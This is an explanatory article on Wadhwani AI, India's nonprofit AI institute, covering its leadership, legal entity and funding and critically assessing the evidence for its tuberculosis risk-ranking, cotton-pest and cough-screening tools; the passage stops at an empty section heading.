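# Wadhwani AI: the leaders and the work of India's nonprofit AI institute

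## The institute, its founders and its three chief executives

Wadhwani AI, in full the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is a nonprofit in Mumbai that builds AI tools for India's ministries and state governments, mainly in health and farming. One of its apps screens people for tuberculosis by the sound of their cough. Another counts the insects in a photograph of a cotton farmer's pest trap. The brothers Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani, both Indian-American technology entrepreneurs, founded the institute, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, inaugurated it on 18 February 2018. Its first chief executive was P. Anandan, a computer scientist. Sameer Garde, a technology executive, succeeded him, followed by Shekar Sivasubramanian, who still runs the institute.

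### The founding

The brothers made their fortunes separately. Romesh Wadhwani built three companies in Silicon Valley, among them Symphony Technology Group. Sunil Wadhwani, who lives in Pittsburgh, co-founded and ran iGate, an IT services firm that grew to more than 34,000 employees before its sale in 2015. Wadhwani AI's *Annual Report 2022* gives the price as $4.5 billion. Indiaspora's short biography, *Sunil Wadhwani*, gives it as $5 billion and lists him as president of Wadhwani AI. Also in 2015, he started a charity that runs free primary-care clinics with Indian state governments and that matters for the institute's legal position.

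Sunil Wadhwani says in a profile in Wadhwani Foundation's *Times100AI* that the institute was founded because AI in the United States, China and Europe was mostly helping people who were already well off. He thought India could lead in using it to help everyone else.

At the launch, the brothers pledged $30 million over the institute's first ten years and promised to be personally involved, according to the release in Punekar News' *Wadhwani AI launches in Mumbai* (2018). The government of Maharashtra, whose capital is Mumbai, joined as a partner to help the institute find problems worth working on, then test and scale the results. Mumbai University would train people, and its vice-chancellor announced plans for a master's degree in data science. The release mentioned no money for either role. A state official said the project had gone from idea to opening in four months, which may explain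 why the initial list of fields was so broad (education, public health, agriculture, infrastructure and financial inclusion).

### Anandan, 2018 to 2021

The founders wanted a research institute and hired a researcher, P. Anandan, to lead it. Anandan received his doctorate from the University of Massachusetts in 1987 and became known for his work in computer vision on estimating motion from a sequence of images. Jio Institute's *Dr. P. Anandan* lists his later posts: assistant professor at Yale until 1991, researcher at the Sarnoff Corporation until 1997, then seventeen years at Microsoft, where he was the founding director of Microsoft Research India from 2005 to 2014. He headed research at Adobe's Indian laboratory in 2016 and 2017.

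After a year in the job he had a staff of 25, about 60% of them in research and engineering, and expected to double the headcount by the end of 2019. He told Goyal, in *How Wadhwani Brothers Sunil And Romesh Are Using AI*, that the institute could develop applications but could not deploy them itself, so it depended on partners who already worked with poor communities. Work had begun on tuberculosis, infant mortality and cotton pests, with pilots due later that year. The institute has worked on all three ever since. Its work on education came later, and infrastructure and financial inclusion, two of the original five fields, hardly figure in its later work.

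### Garde, from June 2021

Anandan left in the first half of 2021. In June the institute named Garde, who had resigned a month earlier as president of Cisco's business in India and its neighbouring countries and had once run Dell in India. He was a manager of large sales and service organisations, not a scientist, and his stated plan reflects that. People Matters' *Ex-Cisco president Sameer Garde joins non- profit Wadhwani AI as CEO* reported that he meant to keep the institute inventing while pressing on with deployment, and to help large social programmes become "AI-ready", meaning that their data and staff would be ready to use such tools. By then the institute worked with almost 40 partner organisations, Nain reported for the trade site HrNxt.

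It is hard to say what Garde changed, because his tenure was short and left little trace. On 1 January 2023 he became chief executive of Capillary Technologies, which sells customer-loyalty software. People Matters' *Capillary Technologies hires Sameer Garde CEO* lists Cisco as his most recent role and mentions his social-sector work only in passing.

### Sivasubramanian, since about 2022

Some online reference entries still list Garde as chief executive, but they are out of date. Sivasubramanian signed the opening letter of the institute's 2022 report as chief executive. The report has a 2023 copyright line, so the handover happened between June 2021 and the report's publication. In the letter, which covers all of 2022, he writes that "we" met three of four goals. He was therefore probably in charge for much of that year, but the exact month he took over is unclear. The date Garde joined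 Capillary doesn't narrow it down, since he may have left the institute well before then.

Sivasubramanian trained as an engineer and has a degree from IIT Bombay and an MBA from the University of Missouri–Kansas City. According to the biography *Shekar Sivasubramanian*, he joined the Indian software industry when it employed fewer than 1,000 people, worked with Carnegie Mellon University for 20 years as an applied scientist in information retrieval and AI, and helped three companies reach valuations above a billion dollars. *Shekar Sivasubramanian*, a speaker profile from the Indian AI conference Cypher, describes his approach as "deployment-first".

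No published brief for his appointment is known, but the 2022 report describes the institute's work around the time he arrived. Its portfolio grew from six "solutions" to twenty in a year. It stopped collecting most of its own data and looked for public programmes that already had data. It also placed teams, which it calls AI Units, inside government offices, including the health ministry's e-health division, the agriculture ministry and the administrations of Madhya Pradesh, Rajasthan and Punjab. Each team was due to have a working demonstration within three months, start pilots within six, and prepare for large-scale use in 12 to 24. Alpan Raval, the chief scientist, wrote that the machine-learning team had turned to execution, and that academic collaborations had developed without publications taking priority over working tools.

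Not all of the twenty solutions were in use. Several were demonstrations built on public data, and Nakul Jain, then director of solutions, called 2022 "the year of definition and development". Sivasubramanian wrote in his letter that the institute had missed one of its four goals, deployment at scale, which Garde had promised to keep pursuing. He set a new aim of reaching 10 crore (100 million) people.

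### A brand name with several namesakes

Wadhwani AI is a brand, not a legal entity. According to Wadhwani AI's *Terms of Use* for the cough-screening app, the name belongs to the artificial intelligence unit of the Lords Education and Health Society (LEHS), and LEHS owns the app jointly with the Central TB Division, the part of India's health ministry that runs the national tuberculosis programme. LEHS is a charity registered under India's Societies Registration Act of 1860. Its other well-known programme is WISH, the primary-care charity that Sunil Wadhwani started in 2015, according to CORE Group's *Lords Education & Health Society (LEHS)*.

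Wadhwani AI was previously part of another body, the National Entrepreneurship Network. Its *Privacy Policy* for the same app describes the operator as the Network's AI unit, at the same registered address in Bangalore, and the 2022 annual report has the same attribution. The current footer of the institute's website names LEHS. The institute therefore moved from the Network to LEHS after the annual report appeared in 2023, and probably before October 2024, when the Gates Foundation made two AI grants to LEHS.

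Grants, tenders and liabilities can therefore sit under the name of Lords Education and Health Society (LEHS), which few people connect with the institute. In November 2025, for example, LEHS sought a contractor to help obtain a manufacturing licence for AI software as a medical device. Its *Request for Proposal (RFP)* (2025) describes Wadhwani AI as the society's "flagship unit". The legal form may also account for a change in Sivasubramanian's title. Wadhwani AI's *Our Team* page lists him as "Head, Wadhwani AI" and Milton Nayak, the chief financial officer, as chief functionary. Newspapers still call Sivasubramanian the chief executive.

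Two other organisations are closely related to the institute. One is a private foundation in California, which called itself the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence in a job advertisement and receives some American grants. The other is Wadhwani AI Global, which announced its launch in September 2025 to take similar tools to Africa, Latin America and other developing regions. Jain left the Indian institute's management to run it. In the announcement, Wadhwani AI Global said the Indian operation would continue independently. It put the brothers' commitment in India at $25 million, $5 million less than the 2018 pledge, and did not explain the difference.

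The remaining namesakes do different work:

- The Wadhwani Foundation, which Romesh Wadhwani founded in 2000, concentrates on job creation and skills, according to New India Abroad's *Wadhwani Foundation spearheading job creation through AI, says CEO Ajay Kela*.
- The Wadhwani School of AI is a teaching and research school at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai. Sunil Wadhwani, a graduate of the university, launched it.
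- The Wadhwani AI Center is a policy research group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Its director since November 2025, as CSIS (2025) announced, is Aalok Mehta, and its subject is largely American AI policy.

### Who pays

The founders were never the institute's only funders. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave $2 million in 2019 for the cotton work and another $1 million in 2022 for the unit inside the agriculture ministry. The institute's 2022 donor list also includes the Gates Foundation, the H&M Foundation, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, the German development agency GIZ and the United States Agency for International Development (USAID).

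Of these, the Gates Foundation has left the clearest records. Gates Foundation's *Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence Foundation* (2019) records a grant of $4,990,516 to the Californian foundation, over 51 months, for work in Asia. The two grants of October 2024 went to LEHS instead. One was $1,808,811 to strengthen India's domestic AI capacity (Gates Foundation, *Lords Education And Health Society*, 2024), and the other was $1,841,162 for AI assistants for front-line workers (a second Gates Foundation record with the same title). Neither record names Wadhwani AI, though it is the society's AI unit and the purposes match its work. In November 2025 the Californian foundation received a further $500,000 to adapt Indian tools for Africa (Gates Foundation, *Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence Foundation*, 2025).

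USAID's support mattered most for the institute's tuberculosis work. The agency gave $2 million in 2020 for forecasting Covid-19 and then supported TRACE-TB, the project under which the institute developed the cough app with the Central TB Division. In early 2025 the Trump administration closed most of USAID. A stop-work order at first froze all of the agency's country-level tuberculosis programmes, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*. In India, the freeze stalled the work of tuberculosis survivors who support other patients, Eco-Business' *US aid freeze leaves TB survivors in India ‘high and dry’* reports.

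The institute very likely lost its contract. An anonymous USAID employee who had received a termination notice told Bloomberg Law that the agency had cancelled its contract for detecting tuberculosis from coughs (*AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down*, 2025). The article does not mention Wadhwani AI, but the description closely fits TRACE-TB. None of these accounts gives the size of the institute's loss or reports layoffs there. The tuberculosis work continued, and Sivasubramanian was still describing it as a current project in October 2026.

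### Size and plans in late 2026

According to Sivasubramanian's interview in Business Standard's *Over 80% of social-sector problems can be solved with AI* (2026), the institute had delivered roughly 25 projects for the central and state governments and employed 450 people, up from the "250+" in an earlier biography, Global Economic Summit's *Shekar Sivasubramanian*. He wants 80 projects within four years and expects investment in them to at least triple, to ₹450 crore (4.5 billion rupees).

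The institute probably plans to add about 1,150 staff, bringing its total from 450 to about 1,600, though the wording of the target in that interview is inconsistent. The article's text says the institute "will hire roughly 1,600 people, up from the 450 it currently employs", and the reprint, *How Wadhwani AI Uses AI To Predict Disease Outbreaks* (Aryan, 2026), has a heading about 1,600 hires, which would bring the total to 2,050. But the original subheading says the workforce will rise to about 1,600. This is much more likely, because "up from the 450" makes sense only if 1,600 is a total, and a total of about three and a half times today's staff would roughly match the growth in projects and money.

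The plan is ambitious for a donor-funded body. Goyal valued the grant the brothers originally promised over ten years at ₹200 crore, less than half the new target of ₹450 crore. It is unclear from the interview whether the ₹450 crore is a yearly sum or a total, and who would provide it.

The institute has also expanded into education and business training. It has built tools that assess how well schoolchildren read aloud. In November 2026, it and LinkedIn launched a year of AI training for 2,000 small-business owners in north-east India, according to Rediff's *Empowering Northeast Entrepreneurs* (2026).

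### Tuberculosis care and "traditional AI"

India has more than a quarter of the world's estimated tuberculosis cases. The Central TB Division heads the national programme and decides which tools it can use. State TB Cells manage the work in each state. Below them, health workers in clinics and villages look for people who may be ill, laboratories test them, and a national database, Ni-kshay, sends the results to the staff who treat patients.

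A person whose symptoms or screening result call for a laboratory test is a *presumptive case*. The cough app can identify a presumptive case, but only the laboratory test can confirm the diagnosis. Treatment lasts for months, and a break of thirty or more consecutive days counts as *loss to follow-up*. Patients who stop treatment may go on infecting others, and the interruption can help drug-resistant strains develop. The institute has built separate tools for several of these stages, including one that reads laboratory tests for drug resistance and one that estimates, when treatment begins, which patients are likely to stop.

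Most of these are what Sivasubramanian calls *traditional AI*, meaning a model for one narrow task. Its developers choose a question with a definite answer, such as how many bollworm moths are in a photograph, gather past examples where the answer is known, and fit a model to them. Such a model can be small enough to work on a phone without a connection, as the cotton app does. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose language or reasoning models of its time, and takes on new tasks from instructions in ordinary language. In his 2022 letter Sivasubramanian made work with language models a fifth goal for the institute. By October 2026 he was describing frontier models as assistants that help his staff analyse data and produce a rough first version, which the staff then refine. The narrow models are easier to evaluate because each gives only one kind of answer, which an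 evaluator can compare with cases whose outcome is already known.

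## Tests of the models: tuberculosis patients who stop treatment, and cotton pests

### Ranking patients by risk

In 2022 the institute published a large test of this kind, *Predicting Treatment Adherence of Tuberculosis Patients at Scale* (Kulkarni, Golechha and colleagues, 2022). Its model ranks patients, as they begin treatment, by their risk of stopping it, known as loss to follow-up. Two of the co-authors worked at the Central TB Division, which supplied the data. India's health workers are supposed to monitor every patient closely but don't have the time, so the ranking is meant to show them where extra effort would do the most good.

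The data came from Ni-kshay and covered 678,952 patients in Karnataka, Maharashtra, Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal in 2020. The models used about 80 fields from each anonymised record, including age, clinic, type of tuberculosis, HIV status and alcohol use. They could not use body weight, because too many records lacked it.

The team trained and selected its models on patients from the first half of 2020 and kept those who started treatment from July to December for a final test. A random split would have made the test easier, because the models would have learned from patients treated in the same weeks as the test patients. In real use, only data from past patients is available. The second half of 2020 was also unusual because Covid-19 was straining the health system, and the recorded rate of loss to follow-up fell from 3.42% to 2.78%.

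With rates that low, accuracy is useless as a measure, because a model that predicted nobody would stop treatment would be right about 97% of the time. Public health experts told the team that health workers can typically give extra attention to about a fifth of their patients. The main measure therefore became recall at 20%, which is the share of patients later lost to follow-up whom the model had ranked in the riskiest fifth. Picking patients at random gives a recall of 20%.

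The best single models were boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it. On a test sample from the first half of the year, three versions of the method scored about 62%, while two deep neural networks designed for tables of data scored about 56%. Averaging the five best models barely improved the score.

The choice of model mattered less than how the team turned words into numbers. Almost all the fields were categories. Some, such as the name of a clinic, had very many possible values, and some contained misspellings. The same boosted trees scored 32% with the worst of the eleven encodings, barely better than a checklist, and 62% with the best, which gives similar numbers to similarly spelled names.

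### From 5,587 patients found to 5,587 saved

Of the 325,190 patients in the final test, about 9,040 were later lost to follow-up. Flagging the top 20% means flagging about 65,000 people.

| How staff choose the 20% | Patients later lost who are on the list | Recall at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The averaged model | 5,587 | 62% |
| Best simple rule | 2,974 | 33% |
| At random | 1,808 | 20% |

The best simple rule was a twelve-item checklist that the team assembled from earlier research and patterns in the data. A shorter rule from the national programme's draft guidelines, based on alcohol, HIV and diabetes, scored 18% on the earlier test sample, slightly worse than chance. The model is a real improvement on both. But only about one in twelve of the patients it flags would have been lost to follow-up, and it misses about 3,450 patients who were lost. That may be acceptable if extra care means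 a phone call, but much less so if it means repeated home visits.

Kulkarni and colleagues count all 5,587 patients as saved from loss to follow-up, assuming that everyone on the list receives intensive help. The count is right only if the help also works every time, and the study did not measure whether it works at all. If extra care kept one in four of these patients in treatment, using the model's list would keep about 1,400 people in treatment, and using the checklist's would keep about 740. These estimates assume that the patients at highest risk respond as well as the others, but they may be the hardest to keep in treatment, for instance because they migrate for work.

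It is also unclear how much of the model's input data would be available on a patient's first day. The most useful field recorded whether Ni-kshay held the patient's bank details, which the government needs to pay a monthly nutrition allowance. The team's explanation is that the money keeps people in treatment, but patients who stay in touch with a clinic may simply be more likely to supply their details. The second most useful field recorded whether a laboratory test was for diagnosis or follow-up, and a patient who has had a follow-up test has usually been in care for a while. The team asked experts to check for information that was entered later. If they missed any, the model's scores on old records are too high.

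Dr Shewade, a scientist involved in Tamil Nadu's system for predicting TB deaths, has raised a similar objection. Shewade told The Week's *Tamil Nadu first state to implement TB death prediction model* (2025) that Ni-kshay's baseline fields become available only about three weeks into treatment, too late for prediction. Tamil Nadu instead uses five triage measurements that staff record within a day. The delay matters most for predicting deaths, because many occur early. Patients are counted as lost to follow-up only after missing at least thirty days of treatment, so a forecast made three weeks into treatment could still help, though staff would have less time to act on it.

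### Where the model does worse

The model's performance varied widely by state. With a single cut-off for all four states, it flagged 25% of patients in Uttar Pradesh but only 11% in West Bengal, where it found 40% of those later lost to follow-up. When the team flagged the fifth of patients at highest predicted risk in each district, recall rose to 57% in West Bengal and from 52% to 67% in Karnataka, but fell from 67% to 61% in Uttar Pradesh. Overall recall barely changed. District cut-offs are also more practical because no office gets a list far longer than its staff can handle.

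The model also identified a smaller share of the women who later stopped treatment (56%) than of the men (65%), leaving about 1,400 of these women off the list. Women stop treatment less often than men, which partly explains why the model flagged fewer of them.

The team tried two corrections. In one, it trained a separate model for each weak district, with ten extra copies of that district's patient records in the training data. In the nine districts where recall had been below 30%, average recall rose from 17% to 33%. Across all districts, however, it fell from 59% to 57%.

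The other correction kept the model and moved the cut-offs to even out recall between groups. In a separate analysis, 26 districts had recall below 30%, and this correction raised their average from 17% to 40%, mostly by flagging many more people there (21% of patients instead of 8%). Recall over all patients fell from 62% to 56%. When applied to gender, the correction found 16 more women and 21 fewer men, a smaller overall loss than for districts. Which version is better depends on whether the programme wants to find the most patients in total or give every district a fair chance.

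The risk labels for individual patients are less stable than the models' average performance suggests. For 22% of patients, at least one other model with broadly similar performance differed from the best model on whether they were at high risk. The team considered this rate acceptable compared with other datasets, but it is still a good reason not to do less for a patient just because a model labels them low-risk.

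Under the deployment plan, every patient would therefore receive standard care, those on the list would receive extra care, and staff would use their own judgement. The results also suggest that the model needs regular retraining. When the team tested models on patients from June 2020, one trained on data up to May scored 61%, and one trained only on 2019 data scored 57%.

### From study to state programmes

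The institute announced a version of the tool for government clinics in Haryana in April 2023, according to BioSpectrum's *Wadhwani Institute deploys AI solution for TB treatment at govt health facilities* (2023). This version predicted deaths as well as loss to follow-up. Haryana started two years before Tamil Nadu, which The Week's headline gives as the first state with a death-prediction model. The tool was then called CLAMP-TB and is now called PATO (Prediction of Adverse TB Outcomes).

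A health worker gets a list of high-risk patients drawn from Ni-kshay and follows them up by phone or in person. Wadhwani AI's *Helping Health Workers Bridge The Follow-Up Gap in India’s Fight Against TB* describes one worker in Chandigarh who also keeps the list by hand in a pink notebook. Monika Kaura, the tuberculosis officer for Panchkula district in Haryana, said some staff had no laptop or phone to use the tool on. By May 2024 the tool covered 105,258 patients in ten states, and staff had made more than 16,000 calls and visits.

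Later totals are less certain. A Wadhwani AI page gives 267,000 enrolled patients as of July 2025 in its headline figures but 147,000 in the text, probably left over from an earlier version. The text also gives nearly 35,000 high-risk patients and 22,000 interventions. If those numbers cover the same period, at least about 13,000 high-risk patients had no recorded intervention. ThePrint's *Haryana uses AI to speed up TB elimination* (2026) reported that Haryana alone had identified 18,591 high-risk patients by March 2026.

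The institute reports a 20% reduction in adverse outcomes among patients who received follow-up. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told parliament that adverse outcomes had fallen by 27% after deployment. IANS's *AI-based solutions transforming public health system in India* carried the ministry's figure in March 2025, and an official statement in NDTV's *AI In Healthcare* repeated it before India's AI summit in February 2026. There is no known published method for either figure, and no known outcome study with a comparison group.

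Without one, we can learn little about the tool from either figure. Patients whom a health worker managed to reach are different from those who had moved away or stopped answering the phone, and would probably have done better anyway. A before-and-after comparison could also mislead, because tuberculosis care in India was already improving. The national rate of loss to follow-up was about 3% in 2020, and Wadhwani AI's *Antimicrobial Resistance in TB* cites a rate of 2.6% from the government's 2023 report, which covers patients from before the Haryana launch. Deaths have fallen too. Open Magazine's *India’s TB Mortality Fell 38%. How Far Is It From Ending TB?* (2026) gives the World Health Organization's estimate of the decline since 2015.

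The tool may well help. The rollout reached states one after another, so it would have been fairly easy to compare clinics that had the list with similar clinics still waiting for it. The institute plans to build PATO into Ni-kshay for about 2.5 million patients a year, and that comparison will no longer be possible once every clinic has the tool.

### How CottonAce works

The institute did run a trial with a comparison group for CottonAce, its cotton app. The main pest is the pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae bore into cotton bolls and eat the seeds. It has evolved resistance to the cotton genetically modified to kill it. Ghate and Kulkarni (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence & Nature-Based Solutions in Agriculture* that pesticide works only during the few days when the larvae are exposed on the plant. Spraying the adult moths is useless, and so is spraying once the larvae are inside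 the boll. A farmer therefore needs to know when a new generation is about to hatch, and the number of adult moths in a trap gives a week or two of warning.

Wadhwani AI's *Pest Management in Cotton*, a report on the 2021 season, describes the procedure. From the 45th day after sowing, a farmer keeps two traps in the middle of a one-acre plot. Each contains a lure that attracts male moths with a synthetic version of the female's scent. Once a week the farmer empties the traps, spreads the dead moths on white paper and photographs them with the app. The model finds and counts the bollworms.

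A fixed rule then turns the count into advice, based on the economic threshold, the pest population at which a farmer needs to act to prevent a loss. Green means no bollworm moths, yellow a moderate number and red a large number. Yellow and red alerts come with a recommended pesticide and dose. The usual threshold is eight moths per trap per night. For the first pilot, the institute and an agricultural university lowered it to four, because farmers often need several days to buy pesticide and spray. The farmer with the phone, called a lead farmer, passes the advice on to neighbours.

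In *BOLLWM*, White, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) released 47,851 of the institute's images for other researchers to use. Field workers began taking the photographs in October 2018 on 26 farms around Wardha in Maharashtra, following instructions on lighting, focus and distance. The moths in them are hard to count. Training photographs that contain pests show about 29 on average, each covering about 0.2% of the picture, and in 64% of the photographs at least two overlap. Missing a moth matters most when the count is near the threshold, because the result can then be an all-clear instead of a warning.

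From the 2019 season onwards, all the images came from people using the app and were much less tidy. About 41% of the whole collection shows no pests. Some of these photographs show empty traps, which are useful information and should produce a green alert. Others show household objects, because users were trying out the app or demonstrating it to a friend. The app should reject those photographs, because a count of zero would wrongly suggest that someone had checked a field and found no pests.

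The app therefore checks that a photograph is valid before it counts pests. White and colleagues report that users lose trust when this check fails, and that the institute adapted its models to messier images in work published at the data-mining conference KDD in 2020 and in further work published in 2022. The problem persisted in the 2021 season, when farmers and partner organisations asked for better identification so that pictures without pests would stop triggering alerts.

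### The profit and pesticide figures

Sivasubramanian says the app raised farmers' profits by 26% and cut their pesticide use by 38%. These numbers come from pilots in Maharashtra, Gujarat and Telangana in 2020. At the time, the trade site AgroPages attributed them to an independent assessment and, unlike Sivasubramanian, gave them as maximums. It reported that profit margins rose by "up to 26.5%" and pesticide costs fell by "up to 38%" among farmers who followed the advice.

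According to the institute's 2021 report, an outside agency carried out the assessment in four districts, using yields, costs and prices reported by the farmers. No public copy of the assessment is known. Neither account gives the number of farmers or describes a comparison group, so readers cannot tell how much of the change came from the app. A case study by the Social Enterprise World Forum (SEWF) reports smaller changes, with profits up 20% and pesticide costs down 25%.

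More detail is available on two other comparisons from that year, and in both, the app's users sprayed more. In Karnataka, 38 farmers who followed the advice harvested 15.3 quintals an acre (a quintal is 100 kilograms), against 13.1 for about 40 who did not. Those who followed it also got a better price, but they sprayed three times on average instead of twice. The farmers chose whether to follow the advice, so the more careful growers may have been more likely to follow it.

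Near Wardha, Ghate and Kulkarni compared a village that used the app with one that did not. The village with the app harvested 4.7 quintals an acre and the other 3.1, but the first had already been ahead by 1.3 quintals in the previous three years, so the gain was 0.3. The article reports this as 25% because it divides by the earlier gap between the villages. If the first village's yield had fallen as much as the second's, it would have harvested 4.4 quintals an acre, and the gain over that is about 7%. With one village on each side, a local difference in rain or soil could account for it.

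### The 2021 trial

The institute's own trial, in the 2021 season, was much larger but not randomised. Partner organisations chose the farmers, partly by whether they were willing and had a smartphone, and matched each app user with a farmer from the same village who didn't have the app. The trial was planned for 60 districts in ten states, but usable data came from only 17 districts in five states, covering 577 app users and 479 comparison farmers. The p-values below give the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the app made no difference, and researchers usually look for a value under 0.05.

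| All five states | App users | Comparison farmers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton bolls damaged | 10.3% | 9.6% | 0.09 |
| Average pink bollworm sprays | 0.91 | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| Yield, quintals per acre | 5.06 | 4.78 | 0.19 |

None of the overall differences passes that test, and boll damage was slightly higher among users. The institute emphasises three results from single states: fewer sprays in Gujarat, and less boll damage and higher yields in Telangana. But it made 14 such comparisons, and one or two could easily look significant by chance.

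The result for boll damage in Telangana has the smallest p-value, 0.002, but the test treats 11,880 bolls as independent observations when they came from 594 farmers, about 20 each. Bolls on the same farm share pests, so the real uncertainty is greater. The institute also counted missing values as zero, which it concedes may have been wrong.

The app may still be useful despite its weak result in 2021. Ghate and Kulkarni blame unusually heavy rain, which kept pest numbers down and left little damage to prevent. The second wave of Covid-19 also disrupted training and supervision. Use was low, with 6,284 farmers opening the app an average of 1.8 times each over the season instead of every week as intended. Some had lent their phones to their children for lessons, and others stopped checking their traps after the first picking. Before the season, the institute had hoped to get its advice to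 300,000 farmers that year.

The institute promised a more careful study for the 2022 season, with trained evaluators and better checks on the data. No published results from that study are known. Instead, the work expanded to other crops, with a $3.3 million grant from Google.org, according to SEWF, and contributed to the agriculture ministry's national pest system. The 2021 trial is still the best public evidence on whether CottonAce helps farmers, and it found no clear overall benefit.

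## Tools in government use: what the reported figures show

Government bodies use several of the institute's other tools every day. Most of the public evidence about these tools is counts, such as people screened, consultations recorded or alerts issued. The counts show that officials and health workers use the tools, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone's health or harvest has improved, because the ministries and the institute rarely publish what happened afterwards.

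### Screening for tuberculosis by cough

The Central TB Division uses Cough Against TB mainly through community health officers, who staff village-level clinics. The officer records a person's cough on a smartphone and enters their symptoms. The app turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how its frequencies change over time. A model then uses the spectrogram and the symptoms to classify whether the person is a presumptive TB case. The app works offline and needs no extra equipment, which helps in hilly states such as Mizoram and Nagaland, where getting samples to a laboratory is difficult.

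The app's result is advisory. Rouf Ahmad Tramboo, who supervises a tuberculosis centre in Kashmir, told The National (*AI app to tackle TB in Kashmir by listening to coughs*, 2023) that health workers can still decide for themselves whether someone needs a further test. In practice, a negative result may mean that no further test is done. RL Chungnungi, a health officer in Mizoram, told Wadhwani AI that staff don't need to test people the app has cleared. This saves tests, but anyone the app wrongly clears goes home undiagnosed.

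By July 2025 the app had screened more than 122,000 people and identified 20,815 presumptive cases, according to Wadhwani AI's *Using the sound of a cough to fight a global epidemic*. By the end of November 2025 the number screened had reached 162,000, according to a minister's reply in IANS's *AI-based diagnostic tools boosting TB, diabetes care*. In March 2026 the government's Press Information Bureau repeated that total in *India Speeding Towards TB Elimination*. The same document reports that India's national campaign had screened more than 200 million people since December 2024. The app's total is less than a thousandth of that, although its count began earlier, in March 2023.

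According to all these sources, the app also found 12–16% more tuberculosis cases. *Measures taken by the government to use AI in the public health* (Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, 2025) has the fullest wording, describing an "additional yield" of cases that conventional screening might have missed. There is no known study behind the figure, and none of the sources gives the number of cases or explains the comparison.

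Some of the gain, if it is real, may have little to do with the model's accuracy. Mimi Klalroliani, another health officer in Mizoram, said people were unconvinced when staff went through a list of symptoms, but became more willing to take a laboratory test when the app flagged them. That would be a benefit in itself. The health camps and staff training that came with the app could also have raised the number of cases found. The "additional yield" figure may also leave out cases the app missed, since staff can't know how many there were unless they also tested people it had cleared.

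A study of Qure.ai's chest X-ray software reports how many of the people it flagged took a laboratory test and how many had tuberculosis. For Cough Against TB, only the numbers of people screened and flagged are public. In Delhi's slums, health workers X-rayed 168,568 people, about as many as Cough Against TB has screened in total. Qure.ai's software flagged 18,377 of them, 16,866 of those took a laboratory test, and 877 had tuberculosis, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). These figures still exclude cases the software missed, because staff offered the test only to people it had flagged.

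### How accurate is the cough app?

A screening test needs two accuracy figures: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. *Solicited Cough Sound Analysis for Tuberculosis Triage Testing* (Huddart, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the World Health Organization's target for a community test as at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The institute has no known published figure for either.

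The app's counts allow a rough estimate of its specificity. It flagged about 17% of the people it screened. Since few people in a community screening have tuberculosis, most of those flags were probably false alarms, and the app must have cleared roughly 83% of people without the disease, comfortably above the target. But a tool that flagged one in six people at random would have about the same specificity, so the missing sensitivity figure matters most.

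*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* (Sahoo, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies published up to the end of 2024, none of which covered Cough Against TB. The pooled results from seven of them showed a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89%. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be high, and only one of the 14 studies had tested its model in ordinary clinical use. Several of the reviewers work for the health ministry's own technology-assessment network. They call for clinical studies at several sites before health services adopt such tools, but the ministry had already been using the institute's app for three years.

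Tests on more varied patients give lower scores. Huddart and colleagues released more than 700,000 cough sounds from 2,143 patients in seven countries, holding back about half the patients for testing outside models. According to Stop TB Partnership's *AI-Powered Cough Analysis and Monitoring*, algorithms in the resulting competition scored between 0.69 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The held-back group includes 122 people from India. Testing Cough Against TB on this group would be a relatively easy first check, though everyone in the dataset had been coughing for at least two weeks, unlike many people at a village screening.

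Published figures exist for two Indian competitors, TimBre and Swaasa. *Diagnostic accuracy of the TimBre acoustic device for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Tejesh, Manna and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of TimBre. Swaasa's maker gave its own estimate to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

The sensitivity and specificity labels in a Zambian study are almost certainly swapped, which makes its model appear to meet the WHO target. *AI-enabled tuberculosis screening in a high-burden setting using cough sound analysis* (Ma, Mirheidari and colleagues, 2025) covers 201 tuberculosis patients, 150 people with other respiratory diseases and 149 healthy people. It reports 90.3% sensitivity and 73.1% specificity. When the healthy people are left out, the reported sensitivity falls to 80.6% and the specificity stays the same. This can't be right, because removing healthy people doesn't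 change how many tuberculosis patients the model catches. The study's other accuracy figures also add up only if the two labels are swapped. The model therefore probably caught 73% of the tuberculosis patients. It might still reach 90% with a different cut-off, but with more false alarms.

| Screening method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| WHO target | at least 90% | at least 70% |
| Asking about a prolonged cough | 42% | 73% |
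| Asking about symptoms more broadly | 71% | 64% |
| TimBre, pooled | 71% | 76% |
| Swaasa, maker's estimate | about 80% | about 65% |
| Zambian model, labels swapped | 73% | 90% |
| Cough Against TB | no known figure | roughly 83%, inferred |

The figures for prolonged cough come from Tejesh and colleagues, and those for broader symptoms come from Ma and colleagues. The broader symptom check is the fairer comparison for the institute's app, because officers in Mizoram previously asked about cough, fever, weight loss and night sweats. The app needs to do better than that check to be worth using, and it is unclear whether it does.

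The Zambian results also suggest that a cough model is likely to make more errors on people with respiratory diseases other than tuberculosis. With the labels swapped, the model cleared nearly all the healthy people but only 81% of this group. Adfar Yaseen, who heads Kashmir's tuberculosis division, told The National that asthma and chronic lung disease are common there. She also said the app was as effective as an X-ray, but the article gives no test results to support this.

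CNA's *From coughs to X-rays* (2026) reports that health AI in rural India will spread only if it fits the routines of workers who already have heavy workloads. In Mizoram, the institute trained 300 health officers across 115 camps, and it says the training reduced their initial resistance.

### The self-check app

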